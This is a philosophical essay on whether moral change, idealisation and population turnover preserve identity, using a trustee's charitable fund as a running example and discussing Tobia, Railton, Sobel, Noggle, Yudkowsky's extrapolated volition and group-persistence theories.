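In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the brain of Phineas Gage, an American railway worker. People who knew him said the rude and impulsive man who recovered was "no longer Gage". Philosophers have used his case to argue that a large enough change of character seems to end a person. Tobia asked what people would think if an accident had made a cruel man kind.

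He gave each of 140 people one of two stories. In one, a very kind Phineas becomes very cruel, and in the other a very cruel Phineas becomes very kind, so the amount of change is about the same. Participants then rated their own view on a scale from 1 to 7, where 1 meant agreeing with Art, who thinks Phineas has changed but is still the same person, and 7 meant agreeing with Bart, who thinks the original man no longer exists. The average rating was 3.26 when Phineas became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind.

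A second experiment, also with 140 people, reversed the story of the Russian. In the reversed version, the young man opposes socialism, arranges to keep the land from the peasants, and in later life wants to give it to them. The averages were 3.63 for the original story and 2.85 for the reversed one. In both versions the young man calls his later self corrupted, so that word alone cannot explain the difference. The result is still harder to interpret than the one about Phineas, because participants had to choose between "same person, so he can release his wife" and "different person, so he cannot". Anyone who simply wanted the peasants to have the land would lean towards "different" in the first story and "same" in the second.

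Tobia finds the pattern in fiction too. In Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, surgery makes the mentally disabled Charlie Gordon highly intelligent, but he later loses everything he has gained. Some readers see the intelligent Charlie as his real self and his decline as a kind of death. Yet Charlie ends the book very much as he began it, so the two changes are about equally large.

The evidence supports a difference of degree between improvement and decline, not the stronger claim that people think improvement preserves a person and decline destroys one. All four of Tobia's averages are below 4, so participants on average leaned towards "same person" even when a kind man became cruel. According to *Investigating the Moral Self*, Prinz and Nichols found in 2016 that moral improvement and moral decline both disrupted identity more than memory loss did.

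William Hirstein, whose view appears in a *Neuroethics* symposium on Tobia's work, suggests that in the original case Gage may have lost rational capacities that personal identity requires, in which case becoming nastier was not what mattered. This could explain why people doubt that the injured Gage is Gage, but not why they judge Tobia's kind and cruel versions of Phineas differently, since both have the same injury. It would not apply to Ruth, who reasons as well at sixty as she did at thirty.

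### Expected change

Ruth may judge her own changes differently from how others judge them. In *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, Molouki and Bartels (2017) ran five studies on how people think about changes in themselves. Improvements disrupted people's sense of continuity less than changes for the worse. A change for the worse was highly disruptive to people who expected to improve, but less so to people who expected to get worse. In general, changes that matched someone's expectations and desires were the least disruptive.

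Molouki, Chen and colleagues suggest an explanation in *How personal theories of the self shape beliefs about identity continuity*. People's idea of who they are includes a theory of how they will develop, and a change threatens identity when it conflicts with that theory. The churches may feel like part of the same life to Ruth if she always assumed she would grow more religious with age, as her mother did, but the change could feel like a break if she thought of herself as someone who would never lose interest in the poor.

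The feeling of continuity is a poor test of whether a change should count. A person who has resigned herself to becoming selfish may feel no break when it happens. Her expectation explains the feeling but gives the trustee no extra reason to follow her selfish wishes.

### Whose idea of improvement

"Better" in these experiments means better according to the person answering. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two earlier studies with 803 Americans. They asked participants whether a change reflected someone's true self, defined as the deepest and most essential part of a person. On a nine-point scale, good changes averaged 6.8, neutral ones 5.7 and bad ones 5.2. Of the eight moral changes described, one about a romantic partner showed no clear difference between good and bad, and one about a boss showed the reverse, with the bad change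 rated higher than the good one.

Their second study described changes that liberals would welcome, such as from denying global warming to supporting the environment, and changes that conservatives would welcome, such as from atheism to religion. Each group saw more of the true self in people who had moved towards its own values. Liberals gave the liberal changes an average of 6.1 and the conservative ones 4.9, while conservatives gave the conservative changes 6.6 and the liberal ones 5.6. The effect was much larger than in the original 2014 study.

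Earlier work cited by Lee and Feldman found that people in several cultures tend to see the true self as good. But cultures may differ in what makes people feel continuous over time. *Being oneself through time* (2024) surveyed 7,287 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations and found several bases for that feeling, including stability and a sense of one's life as a story. When Ruth turns to churches, someone who relies on stability might see a break, while someone who relies on a story might see the change as part of her continuing story. Most of the experiments on moral change used American participants, so their rankings may not hold elsewhere.

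### A new person or a changed one

The main criticism of this research is that it may not be about numerical identity. Starmans and Bloom (2018), in *Nothing Personal*, argue that many of the experiments fail to separate identity from similarity. The wording of the questions supports them, since a scale from "the same person as before" to "completely different now" fits a question about resemblance. Similarly, a wife who says that her husband sometimes seems like a stranger does not usually mean that the man she married no longer exists. Participants may be reporting that moral change makes people very unlike their former selves, a fact about qualitative identity.

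De Freitas and colleagues (2018) reply that the simplest reading of the findings is that people take moral goodness to define the person: "Eliminate this quality, and you eliminate the person." *The Moral Self and Moral Duties* takes a more promising approach, asking how the loss of someone's morality affects what others owe him. If people believed that a new individual had taken Jim's place, they should doubt that promises made to Jim are owed to the newcomer. Even this test is not conclusive, because people may also think they owe less to a man who has become cruel while believing he is the same man.

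Tobia's experiments are less open to the criticism than most, since Bart says outright that the original man no longer exists. But they also count against the stronger reading of the results, because even with the question this explicit, the average participant leaned towards saying that the man had survived. The safest conclusion is that moral change strongly affects how far someone seems "the same" in some sense, and that few of the experiments show people believing that one individual has replaced another.

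Suppose, though, that some people do believe it. Tobia argues that if the direction of a change has nothing to do with identity, then intuitions about Gage and the Russian partly reflect something irrelevant, and philosophers should trust them less. If direction does matter, then identity itself depends partly on what is good, which has awkward consequences. The injured Gage still seems to be his mother's son, to own the same house and to owe the same taxes. Someone who thinks he is a new man must deny these things or invent a separate "legal identity" to explain them.

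The second option is even harder to defend when someone recovers. Suppose an injury makes a kind woman cruel, and a year later she becomes kind again. If decline replaces a person but improvement preserves one, the cruel woman is not the original woman, and the recovered woman is the same person as the cruel woman. So the recovered woman is not the original either, even though she has the same body, memories and character. This is a strong reason not to make numerical identity depend on whether a change is for better or worse.

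### Reversing the change

Two trustees could therefore look at the same facts about Ruth and disagree about whether she is still the same person. One, who thinks hospitals are the better cause, sees her change as a decline, feels that the real Ruth has gone, and follows the instruction she gave at thirty. The other, who loves old churches, thinks Ruth has finally become herself and follows her wishes at sixty. Both would believe they had decided on the basis of a fact about identity, when they had actually relied on their views about which cause was better.

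The trustee can check for this with Tobia's method, by imagining that Ruth had begun with churches and drifted towards hospitals at the same rate and for the same kinds of reason. If the trustee would call one Ruth "no longer herself" and the other "the same woman, only wiser", the difference comes from the trustee's approval of hospitals. The trustee may still be right to approve, and some changes, such as a turn to cruelty, may justify refusing to follow someone's later wishes. But that refusal needs a moral defence, and claiming that the later person is someone else does not provide one.

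The same check applies to any weight the trustee gives to the links between Ruth's earlier and later selves. A lost concern should lower the total by the same amount whether the trustee admires or regrets what replaced it. An idealised self needs particular care because it is meant to be an improvement, and people are more likely to see the original person in a change they think is for the better.

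## Judging whether an idealised self still speaks for the person

Ruth asked the trustee to spend the money as she would want on reflection, so the trustee has to work out what an idealised Ruth, who has never existed, would want. The trustee can go on imagining her with more knowledge and more years of thought indefinitely, but she may end up with so little in common with the real Ruth that her wants are no guide to Ruth's.

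### The informed self as adviser

Philosophers developed the idea of an idealised self to explain what is good for a person. People want some things only because they are mistaken, so getting what they want is not always good for them. If Ruth wants to support a clinic only because she doesn't know that it has closed, sending it money does her no good. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt therefore based a person's good only on the desires they would have after repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

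Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds it undeniably attractive to tie a person's good to her own motives, since otherwise it is unclear why she should care about it. Informed-self theories try to keep this tie. The motives that count are still hers, even if she would have them only in conditions nobody will ever be in.

What an informed self wants for itself may not help the actual person. An informed Ruth already knows every hospital's record, so she has no wish to see their accounts, while the actual Ruth has good reason to ask for them. Sušnik, discussing a related theory of reasons for action, makes the general point that someone may have a reason to do something only because she is not ideally placed.

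Peter Railton's 1986 version of the theory deals with this by making the informed self an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what he would want his actual self to want or pursue if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. The informed Ruth doesn't want to read the accounts, but she wants the actual Ruth to read them. After imagined centuries of studying architecture, she might long for a survey of medieval mortar, but the survey would be part of Ruth's good only if she also wanted it for the woman who set up the fund, who would find it dull.

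### How far the corrections go

Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, shows how modest corrections lead to an adviser whom the actual person would hardly recognise. Cathy would love a cat but wrongly believes she is allergic, so it seems right to correct false beliefs. Dave is lonely and has never thought of getting a cat, so it seems right to supply missing information too. Some people would enjoy opera only after hearing some, or only after learning how to listen to it, so idealising them means adding experience and education. Others are too impatient to appreciate being parents but could become more patient, so idealising them means changing their character.

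Each correction seems reasonable to anyone who has accepted the previous ones, but there is no neutral way to tell which changes to character are improvements. Personality traits have no standard of correctness comparable to truth for beliefs. If Noggle became more spiritual, he might want a life of meditation, and if he became more worldly, a business degree. Calling one of these traits ideal requires already knowing what is good for him, which is what the theory was meant to explain. The only neutral option seems to be consulting every person he could become, including a Jesuit monk and a neo-Nazi.

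### One mind and many lives

The philosopher David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. To advise Ruth, her informed self has to rank the lives open to her, and to do that she has to know what each is like. If some experiences can only be understood from the inside, she has to live each life, at least in imagination. The writer Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's argument, separates two ways she might do this:

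- In the serial version, she lives the lives one after another and remembers them all. But someone who has already lived forty years as a nun cannot then find out what it is like never to have prayed. Her memories alter every later life, so she is no longer sampling the lives that Ruth could actually lead.
- In the amnesia version, she forgets each life before starting the next, and her memories return at the end. She then experiences each life as Ruth would, but she may have judged the same life differently from within different lives, and she needs some way to decide which judgement to trust.

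Sobel also suggests that the adviser might despise the person she came from, and even wish her dead. Someone who has known every possible life might see Ruth's narrow, forgetful one much as Ruth would see a life after severe brain damage. Gwern dismisses this as obvious anthropomorphism. That reply is fair if the "adviser" is only a calculation, but Railton's theory consults her because she is a version of Ruth with wants of her own, and if she has wants, she may also feel contempt.

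Mark Murphy (1999) quotes a deeper version of Sobel's worry, that the limits the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Ruth may care about hospitals partly because she is afraid of illness and knows her time is short. A woman with unlimited time and understanding might see exactly why Ruth cares about them without caring herself.

Several replies try to make the adviser's task easier. Gwern argues that Sobel's case depends on requiring the adviser never to make a mistake, a standard no method of moral judgement could meet. Stephen Campbell, whom Gwern cites, proposes comparing lives two at a time and accepting rough results, as people do with flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa thinks the adviser can judge a life from facts about it without living it. One of Gwern's readers compares the problem to baldness and suggests that two lives may have no definite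 ranking if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one and others recommend the other.

A trustee who has to divide money between hospitals and churches can accept rough rankings and ties. Tupa's reply is less convincing, because people who know all the facts about opera may still not want to go until they have heard some. Loeb objects that learning enough would take lifetimes, and Gwern answers that a sufficiently powerful mind would not have this problem. Gwern may be right, but such a mind would be even less like Ruth's, so making the adviser more competent gives her less reason to regard the advice as her own.

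### Why Ruth should listen

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Connie Rosati (1995) holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and that an idealised adviser's wishes may not, according to a review by Norlin (1995). Norlin gives the example of someone who upsets her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand fully what this does to them, and once she has it she will want the actual person to be gentler. But the actual person may lack empathy, and so may not care what the adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-loving version of herself wants her to. Noggle quotes the philosopher Mark Johnston as saying that a person may reasonably answer "So what?" when told of such a difference.

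Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. Someone can compare liquorice and peach ice cream without acquiring new tastes. But choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of deliberate insensitivity means choosing which of one's sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Fully appreciating either life requires being a certain kind of person. To appreciate both, an adviser would have to change so completely from one kind of person to the other that she would have no stable character from which to prefer either life.

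Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that this adviser is very hard to imagine. He adds that her objections apply only if "fully informed" means knowing everything about one's options. If it means knowing everything the person can know, Rosati might accept the theory. When Rosati herself links a person's good to that person's concerns, she appeals to a person who is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

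The trustee can therefore ask whether Ruth, when calm and reasonably well informed, would care what this version of herself wanted for her. This is a better test than asking what Ruth could learn, since she could learn a great deal in forty years of study.

Beaulieu's 1997 thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers another of Rosati's objections, that the theory identifies a person with her present motives and so cannot help her decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, she has a reason of her own to listen to a kinder adviser, but the reply gives her no such reason if she is content as she is. The adviser's authority therefore depends on what the actual person already hopes to become.

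### Keeping the core

Noggle's solution is to limit how far idealisation can go. He says an imagined change preserves someone's integrity if it preserves the concerns and commitments that make her life the particular life it is. He treats integrity as a psychological notion, separate from personal identity. Noggle could become the monk or the neo-Nazi and still be numerically the same man, but he could not identify with either now. He pictures a mind as a web in which some beliefs and desires are central and others peripheral. On his view, the trustee should judge what is good for Ruth only from perspectives she could occupy without losing her central beliefs and desires.

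Cathy's cat passes this test, but the neo-Nazi fails it. If helping the poor was central to Ruth at thirty, an idealised Ruth who has lost interest in them does not speak for her, even though she is the same woman. But if hospitals were one good cause among several to her, she could change her mind about them on reflection without losing her integrity.

But Noggle's test can protect mistakes. Suppose a man has built his life around a prophecy that someone forged. Learning this would destroy his central commitments, so an informed version of him would fail the test. Noggle could reply that what the man should do next now depends on what kind of person to become, not on what is good for him as he is. That is reasonable as a definition of well-being, but it is awkward for a trustee instructed to follow what someone would want if he knew more.

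A further argument explains why correcting factual mistakes seems much safer than improving character. In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that what people want determines what is good should idealise those wants at all. We repair a watch because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to repair. Fred's guess about which box holds the diamond is like the watch's reading, because the diamond's location does not depend on him. Correcting the guess helps him get something he already wants. Giving him a new character may instead replace what he wants, and then the improvement needs some other justification.

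### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far an extrapolation can be trusted.

| Measure | What it measures | An example with Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the result is | Equally plausible imagined decades lead to hospitals in some cases and churches in others |
| Muddle | How far the wishes contradict each other | Whichever cause gets the money, she complains that it should have gone to the other |
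| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the result to her present self, and how firm the steps towards it are | She would need years of study to see why the money should go to neither |

Spread and distance can vary separately. Ruth might reach the same conclusion in nearly every imagined future, with hardly any spread, yet that conclusion might make no sense to her today. Extrapolating someone's wish to be a better person can also increase or reduce the spread. In Yudkowsky's example, a man who cannot decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer.

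Yudkowsky measures distance from what a person actually decides, which he calls "ground zero". The distance is short if the person would readily agree with the extrapolated result, and long if they would find it incomprehensible. Giving Fred the box with the diamond is a short distance, and leaving out his wish to kill Steve is a medium one. Yudkowsky says we would probably call the second distance short too if people routinely altered their own minds, so distance depends partly on what people are used to.

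An unfamiliar subject doesn't always put much distance between a person and their idealised self. Fred has never heard of paperclips or the solar system, but his existing wishes would lead him to oppose an artificial intelligence that covered the solar system with paperclips.

Distance depends on whether someone could explain the result to the person at the start, which psychological continuity does not measure. Continuity only requires an unbroken chain, and an imagined education can easily provide one. Fred could learn a little each day until, years later, he reaches a conclusion that today's Fred could not follow, and the distance would then be long. Connectedness does weaken along the way, but it counts all kinds of links and is the same in both directions. Distance can differ by direction, since a highly educated Fred might understand today's Fred while today's Fred understood nothing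 of him. Distance can also be short when few links remain. If Fred lost most of his memories after a blow to the head, he might still agree at once that he wanted the box with the diamond.

Measuring change from the original self also prevents a series of small steps from hiding how large the total change is. Each version of Ruth might readily agree with the next, even though the first would find the last incomprehensible. Yudkowsky accepts that an extrapolation may proceed in stages, with each wiser self redefining wisdom for the next, but he would keep track of the growing distance from the original. He also insists that the extrapolation begin with the current self's own judgement of what wisdom is. This avoids the problem Noggle found in choosing the correct traits, because the person sets the first direction of improvement. The person might still dislike where the series ends.

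He calls all three quantities "ad hoc" and expects something more elegant to replace them. The quantities have no units, and he gives no formula for weighing one against another. The trustee can judge that one extrapolation is more distant than another, but cannot calculate how much weight to give each.

### Warnings and instructions

Distance, spread and muddle should all reduce an extrapolation's influence, but Yudkowsky thinks they should weaken "do this" much sooner than "don't do that". Steering towards one narrow outcome requires much more confidence than avoiding one. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. He doubts that this is a good reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake now, though it probably is a good reason to stop them from destroying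 the cheesecakes they have.

If an idealised version of Ruth who had thought for centuries warned against funding a particular hospital, the trustee could reasonably hold back without understanding why. But the trustee should ignore an order from her to spend everything on one hospital if the reason was just as unclear.

The rule is most convincing when stopping does little harm and leaves other choices open. If a hospital will close without this January's payment, anyone who withholds the money is also deciding what happens to the hospital, so a warning needs stronger evidence to justify stopping.

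Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky is less sure that his rules on influence should be fixed parts of the starting procedure, and treats them instead as rules that people might choose to live under. He worries that they might require so much agreement that nobody could correct the designers' first mistakes.

He is much stricter about people helping other people. A helpful friend should not extrapolate beyond the point where the other person would readily agree, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should defer to him. He thinks people are bad at extrapolating each other and too fond of interfering in each other's lives, though he allows exceptions, such as parents and children. By this standard, the trustee should extrapolate only a short distance from Ruth's current views while she is alive and able to answer.

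He also denies that the result of an extrapolation has moral authority and feels no obligation to change his opinions to match it. This partly answers Rosati, since nobody has to obey an idealised self as a superior. But a system that acts on the idealised self's wishes affects Ruth's life whether or not she accepts them, so she can still ask why those wishes should count as hers.

### Infants, brain damage and dementia

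Yudkowsky cites the cases of infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease to explain why an AI should not simply start from each individual's separate volition. He suspects that some of these minds, if extrapolated entirely on their own, would lack the moral and social complexity to want what most people would call rescue.

Yudkowsky sees the difficulty most clearly in infants. The idea that a baby will become an adult comes from its genes and its parents, not from any goal of the baby's own. If an extrapolation added only knowledge and speed to the infant's existing mind, it might produce an extremely capable infant and never an adult. Yudkowsky would regard this as following a philosophy to an absurd conclusion, though he admits that a later civilisation might see nothing wrong with it. As one alternative, he mentions requiring every mind to grow into some acceptable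 range of states before it decides where to go next, as a six-year-old has to grow up first.

He wants the extrapolated wishes of humanity as a whole to settle this. A collective procedure could later hand decisions to individuals, but an individual one could not change its own basic rules, so it would settle the question of infants from the start. This is a good reason for caution about the procedure, but it does not give the infant values. Depending on the upbringing we imagine, the same baby could become any of a great many very different adults, and the upbringing supplies most of what they care about. The infant could not understand any of these adults. Their wishes may be a sensible guide to caring for the child, but it would be misleading to call them what the child wants.

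Adults who develop dementia have a past that the trustee can use. Suppose Ruth has Alzheimer's disease at eighty-five, enjoys the radio and no longer understands what the fund is. Imagining that she knew more and thought faster is in effect imagining her cured. If the imagined woman closely resembles Ruth at seventy-five, the trustee would do better to look at what Ruth said then. If she is someone new, it is hard to see why she should direct the fund.

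The restored woman may be a dangerous adviser on Ruth's care, for the reason Sobel gave. She may find life with dementia so humiliating that she wants it to end, even though Ruth is content. Railton's formula at least requires her to consider Ruth's actual situation, including the pleasure of the radio, but it can't ensure that she gives that pleasure enough weight. People with severe brain damage from birth are in an even harder position, because they have no earlier adult self to consult and may not be able to grow into one.

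### Saying first what a self is

A machine would need to identify which things have a volition before extrapolating it. A LessWrong contributor called Diego tried to solve this in *On What Selves Are*, the first of three posts in his "CEV (coherent extrapolated volition) sequence". His main claim is that "self" covers several notions. One list he uses, from the psychologist Ulric Neisser, includes a sense of where one's body is, a sense of existing over time and an image of one's social role. Each notion is a cluster of typical features, none strictly necessary, and applies to anything that has enough of them.

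Diego says selves differ from mere organisms and ant colonies in having goals and grammatical language. He proposes that an intelligent machine could identify selves with a version of the Turing test, in which it would converse with a candidate and judge whether the candidate seemed human.

He also holds that someone's goals can change greatly over ten years without a change of self, because a cluster concept still applies after even dramatic change if the change is gradual. As a general rule this is false, since a heap that loses one grain at a time eventually stops being a heap. His point about accountability is a better reason, since a lender needs the person who owes the money to be the person who borrowed it. That supports treating Ruth at sixty as the woman who signed the deed, but it doesn't determine which of her goals the trustee should start from.

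Diego had withdrawn an earlier draft, *CEV Sequence*, after complaints about the writing, and one reader found the new version just as hard to understand. Others objected that children under six might fail the test, and that anyone who did not speak the right language would fail it too. Passing a strict test might be good evidence that something is a person, but failing it shows very little. One reader also asked how Diego could know that ant colonies do not process abstract ideas through chemical signals.

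Another reader asked what the concept was for. If it was meant to cover the people alive today whose volition a machine will extrapolate, he would be happy as long as it included people like him. If it was meant to cover everything whose volition *ought* to be extrapolated, it would have to exclude the Babyeaters, fictional aliens who eat their own children. The Babyeaters could presumably hold a conversation, which a human infant cannot do.

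## Deciding when a changed population is the same population

Coherent extrapolated volition starts from humankind, and many ordinary instructions also name a group instead of a person. Suppose the 10,000 people of Ruth's town set up a fund and tell the same trustee to spend it as the people of the town would want on reflection. Eighty per cent of them would put the town's hospital before its churches. In seventy years, the trustee will have to decide whether the residents are still "the people of the town", and whether their wishes are the town's wishes.

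### Turnover and change within members

Turnover and changes of mind can each happen without the other. If every newcomer holds the same views as the person she replaces, the whole membership can turn over while support for the hospital stays at 80 per cent. If nobody arrives or leaves for thirty years, but three in eight of the hospital's supporters come to prefer churches, support falls to 50 per cent.

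Turnover alone can produce the same fall. Suppose 1 per cent of residents die or leave each year, whatever their age, and an equal number are born or move in. After *n* years, the share of original residents remaining is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is 49.5 per cent after seventy years. If nobody changes her mind and only 20 per cent of each year's newcomers prefer the hospital, a majority for the hospital becomes a narrow majority for churches.

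| Years | Originals left, if people go at random | Originals left, if everyone lives to exactly 100 | Support for the hospital, if people go at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 30 | 74% | 70% | 64% |
| 70 | 49.5% | 30% | 49.7% |
| 100 | 37% | 0% | 42% |
| 200 | 13% | 0% | 28% |

The random figures overstate how many originals remain, since no one lives 200 years. The middle column assumes a town with equal numbers of people at every age, where no one moves away and everyone dies on their hundredth birthday. This town also replaces 1 per cent of its people each year, but its last original resident dies after a century. The annual turnover rate is therefore of little use for estimating how many originals are left unless we also know who is leaving.

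A poll every ten years would not show the trustee which kind of change had taken place. Someone would have to question the same people repeatedly to find that out.

### A population as a set

The strictest account identifies a population with the set of its members. A set can't gain or lose members and remain the same set, so any birth or death in a town ends one population and begins another. Lasagni (2022), in *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change*, gives the example of a philosophy journal's editorial board. If one editor retires and another replaces her, this account implies that the old board no longer exists. Hardly anyone talks about boards or towns this way.

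Two distinct groups can also have exactly the same members. If the same six people make up a hospital committee and a chess club, there is only one set of people, but the committee can go bankrupt without the club owing anything. In *What are groups?*, Ritchie (2013) lists six features that all groups seem to share and argues that identifying a group with a set, plurality, fusion or aggregate of people always fails to explain at least one of them.

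Lasagni describes a more flexible version by Nikk Effingham, who treats a group as a set of pairs, each consisting of a moment and the people who belong to the group at that moment. A baker can be in Monday's pair and missing from Tuesday's, though the set of pairs never changes. Isaac Wilhelm builds groups out of momentary stages, much as Lewis built persons. On either proposal, a town can survive the baker's death. But the trustee wants to know which later people belong with the founders, and the pairs and stages are only a way to record the answer once somebody has it.

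### A population as a structure

Aristotle raises this question in *Politics* when discussing unpaid debts. After a democracy replaces a tyranny, some people refuse to honour the city's contracts because, they say, the tyrant, not the state, made them. To judge this excuse, we have to know when a state is still the same state. Aristotle considers comparing the city to a river, which remains the same river although its water keeps flowing away. By that standard, the city would last as long as the same stock of people lived in the same place.

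Aristotle prefers to compare a state to a chorus. The same singers can form a tragic chorus and then a comic one, but the chorus is different because its form has changed. A state is a partnership of citizens in a constitution, so its sameness "consists chiefly in the sameness of the constitution", whether the inhabitants are the same or entirely different. Ruth's town would therefore still be the same town after everyone in it had died and been replaced, but perhaps not after a coup, even one that came the day after it set up the fund. Aristotle adds that whether a state ought to keep its engagements after such a change is a separate question, so even a new state might have to pay the old one's debts.

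Ritchie has a similar, modern theory, in which a group is a structure that particular people realise. The structure is a network of positions, such as mayor, councillor and voter, and the relations between them. One person can replace another in a position. The theory is meant for organised groups, such as teams and committees, which Ritchie distinguishes from groups whose members merely share a feature. In 1984, Peter French similarly distinguished aggregates, such as a queue, which become different collections whenever someone joins, from conglomerates, such as a company, which do not.

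A structured group can also make decisions, which makes it easier to attribute values to it. Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that organised groups can be agents, discuss cases like this one. Three councillors will fund a new hospital wing only if the town needs it and can afford it.

| | Does the town need it? | Can the town afford it? | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|
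| Councillor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Councillor B | Yes | No | No |
| Councillor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the council votes on the wing itself, the wing loses by two to one. If it votes on the two reasons and then draws the conclusion, it funds the wing. So the town's official wishes can change when the council alters its voting procedure, even if there is no turnover and nobody changes their mind. A trustee who infers the town's values from council decisions has to watch for this third source of change.

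Lasagni rejects the complaints that structural accounts make members irrelevant and structure rigid. A structure can require a particular person in a particular position. The band Florence and the Machine has changed its musicians and remained the same band to its fans, but many of them would say it was over if the singer, Florence Welch, left. A structure can also vary within limits that depend on the social facts behind it. In 2020 a referendum reduced the Italian parliament from 945 members to 600, and since Italian law provides for such changes, it is natural to say that the same parliament got smaller.

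Lasagni leaves open how to identify the social facts that set the limits, and what happens when those facts change too. This matters over long periods, because a town could amend one clause of its charter each year, always by a legitimate procedure, until none of the original clauses remained and it had become a hereditary dictatorship that the founders would have fought. Appealing to structure therefore doesn't remove the heap problem.

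### A population as a lineage

Biologists face a similar puzzle, because a species changes over time and outlives all of its organisms. Michael Ghiselin proposed in *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974) that a species is an individual, like a single person, rather than a class of similar things. Its name is a proper name, it has no defining properties, and organisms are its parts rather than its members. David Hull's *A Matter of Individuality* (1978) likewise treats species as historical entities located in space and time. On this view, ancestry makes someone part of humankind. A creature on another planet with no human ancestors would not be human even if it were exactly like us, while a descendant of ours who was very different from us might still be human.

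Dupré (2017) says in *The metaphysics of evolution* that Ghiselin and Hull persuaded most philosophers in the field that a species is an individual rather than a class. He compares a species replacing its organisms to a body renewing its cells. Michael Ruse had objected that a species' supposed parts are scattered and connected only by descent, which makes descent look like a property that defines a class. Dupré answers that a species is a process, like a storm, and that the parts of a process belong together because of the causal connections between them, such as descent. He adds that nobody expects a thunderstorm to have precise edges.

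This is a good answer to Ruse, but the trustee needs to know when a lineage ends. A split into two lineages is an obvious place to stop counting it as one species, but a lineage can also change enormously without splitting. *individuality and macroevolutionary theory* quotes the biologists Eldredge and Cracraft, who contrast discrete species, which have origins and definite terminations, with species that are only arbitrary segments of a continuum. An unbranching lineage might still contain a real boundary if species are discrete, but if they are arbitrary segments, the person who names them decides where one ends and the next begins.

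In *Individuality and the Existence of Species Through Time* (1998), David Baum accepts that branching is the most obvious place to divide a lineage into species, but denies that the individuality of species is enough to justify dividing it there. He also holds that species, like other individuals, have fuzzy boundaries. *Integration, individuality and species concepts* (2002) argues that a species at one time and its lineage through time are different kinds of entity, because organisms alive at the same time interact and can evolve as a whole, while a lineage does neither.

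The same distinction applies to the town. Today's residents can argue and compromise with each other, but not with the residents of a century ago, who can influence them only through what they left behind. Descent makes the two groups part of one history, but it is no reason to expect them to agree on anything.

### A people and its culture

Parfit's *Personal Identity and Rationality* (1982) lists four kinds of continuity in a nation's survival: demographic, territorial, cultural and political. On a cultural account, a people lasts as long as each generation passes on enough of its language, customs and stories to the next. A closely related account requires members to see themselves as the same people as their predecessors.

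These accounts suit exiles who have lost their land and government but still teach their children the old language. They also include adopted children, whom a strict rule of descent would leave out. But if culture wears away a little in each generation, as Ruth's memories did each year, the latest generation may share almost nothing with the first. Self-understanding can survive this loss, but it can also be mistaken. Residents may believe they are carrying on the founders' way of life even though they can no longer read the founders' letters.

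A cultural test poses a particular danger for value extrapolation, because values are part of a culture. If the trustee counts people as the town's people only while they share the founders' values, anyone whose values change no longer belongs to the town. The town's values can then never change, and the founders win every dispute by definition. The test is safer if it relies on things like language and shared institutions, and leaves residents free to disagree about the hospital.

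### Clubs, nations and minds

Parfit takes up Hume's comparison of the soul to a commonwealth because most of us already believe about nations what he wants us to believe about people. France exists, but not separately from its citizens and territory. Its existence just involves those citizens living together in certain ways on that territory.

His other example is a club that meets for several years and then stops. Some years later, a few of its members start meeting again under the same name and rules. The old club might have had a rule that settles whether they have reconvened it or started another just like it. If it had no such rule, and the people involved have no answer either, the question is empty in Parfit's sense.

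The same could happen to Ruth's town. If a flood scattered the residents and a third of them rebuilt ten years later under the old charter, the question "Is this the same town?" might have no answer unless the charter covered such a case. Parfit observes that even people who think personal identity is a further fact accept that such a question about a nation can lack an answer. The lack of an answer is easier to accept about a town than about oneself, because a town has no point of view from which to ask "Will I feel that pain?"

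But a town also lacks much of what helped the trustee with Ruth. Parfit himself calls the comparison between a society and a person superficial at best, and absurd when applied to the whole of mankind. A population has no single mind whose memories could link its stages. At sixty, Ruth could say what she had meant by the instruction she gave at thirty. Once the last founder has died, nobody in the town can remember what the founders meant. Even if the minutes are excellent, a resident who reads them is learning about other people, much like someone reading a biography.

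The difference also affects authority. Ruth's later wishes had some claim on the trustee because she had changed her own mind. After complete turnover, the residents who wanted the hospital have died or moved away without changing their minds, and the new residents want something else. The trustee may still have good reason to listen to the new residents, but that reason can't be that the founders changed their minds.

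### Three ways for the town to change

The accounts disagree most clearly when applied to particular cases, such as the following three. In the first, ordinary generations succeed each other for 150 years under the same charter. In the second, parents in each generation make small changes to their children's genes, and after forty generations the residents could no longer have children with anyone like the founders. In the third, families from elsewhere gradually replace the old families, who move away or die out.

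| Is it the same population? | Ordinary generations | Slow biological change | Replacement by newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set | No | No | No |
| Structure | Yes, if the charter lasts | Yes, if the charter lasts | Yes, if the charter lasts |
| Lineage | Yes | Yes, unless there is a reason to cut the lineage | Depends on who has children with whom |
| Culture | Yes, if children learn it | Yes, if children learn it | Yes, if newcomers learn it |

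The ordinary turnover of generations is the easiest case. Only the set account implies that the population is no longer the same, because on that account even one death makes it a different population.

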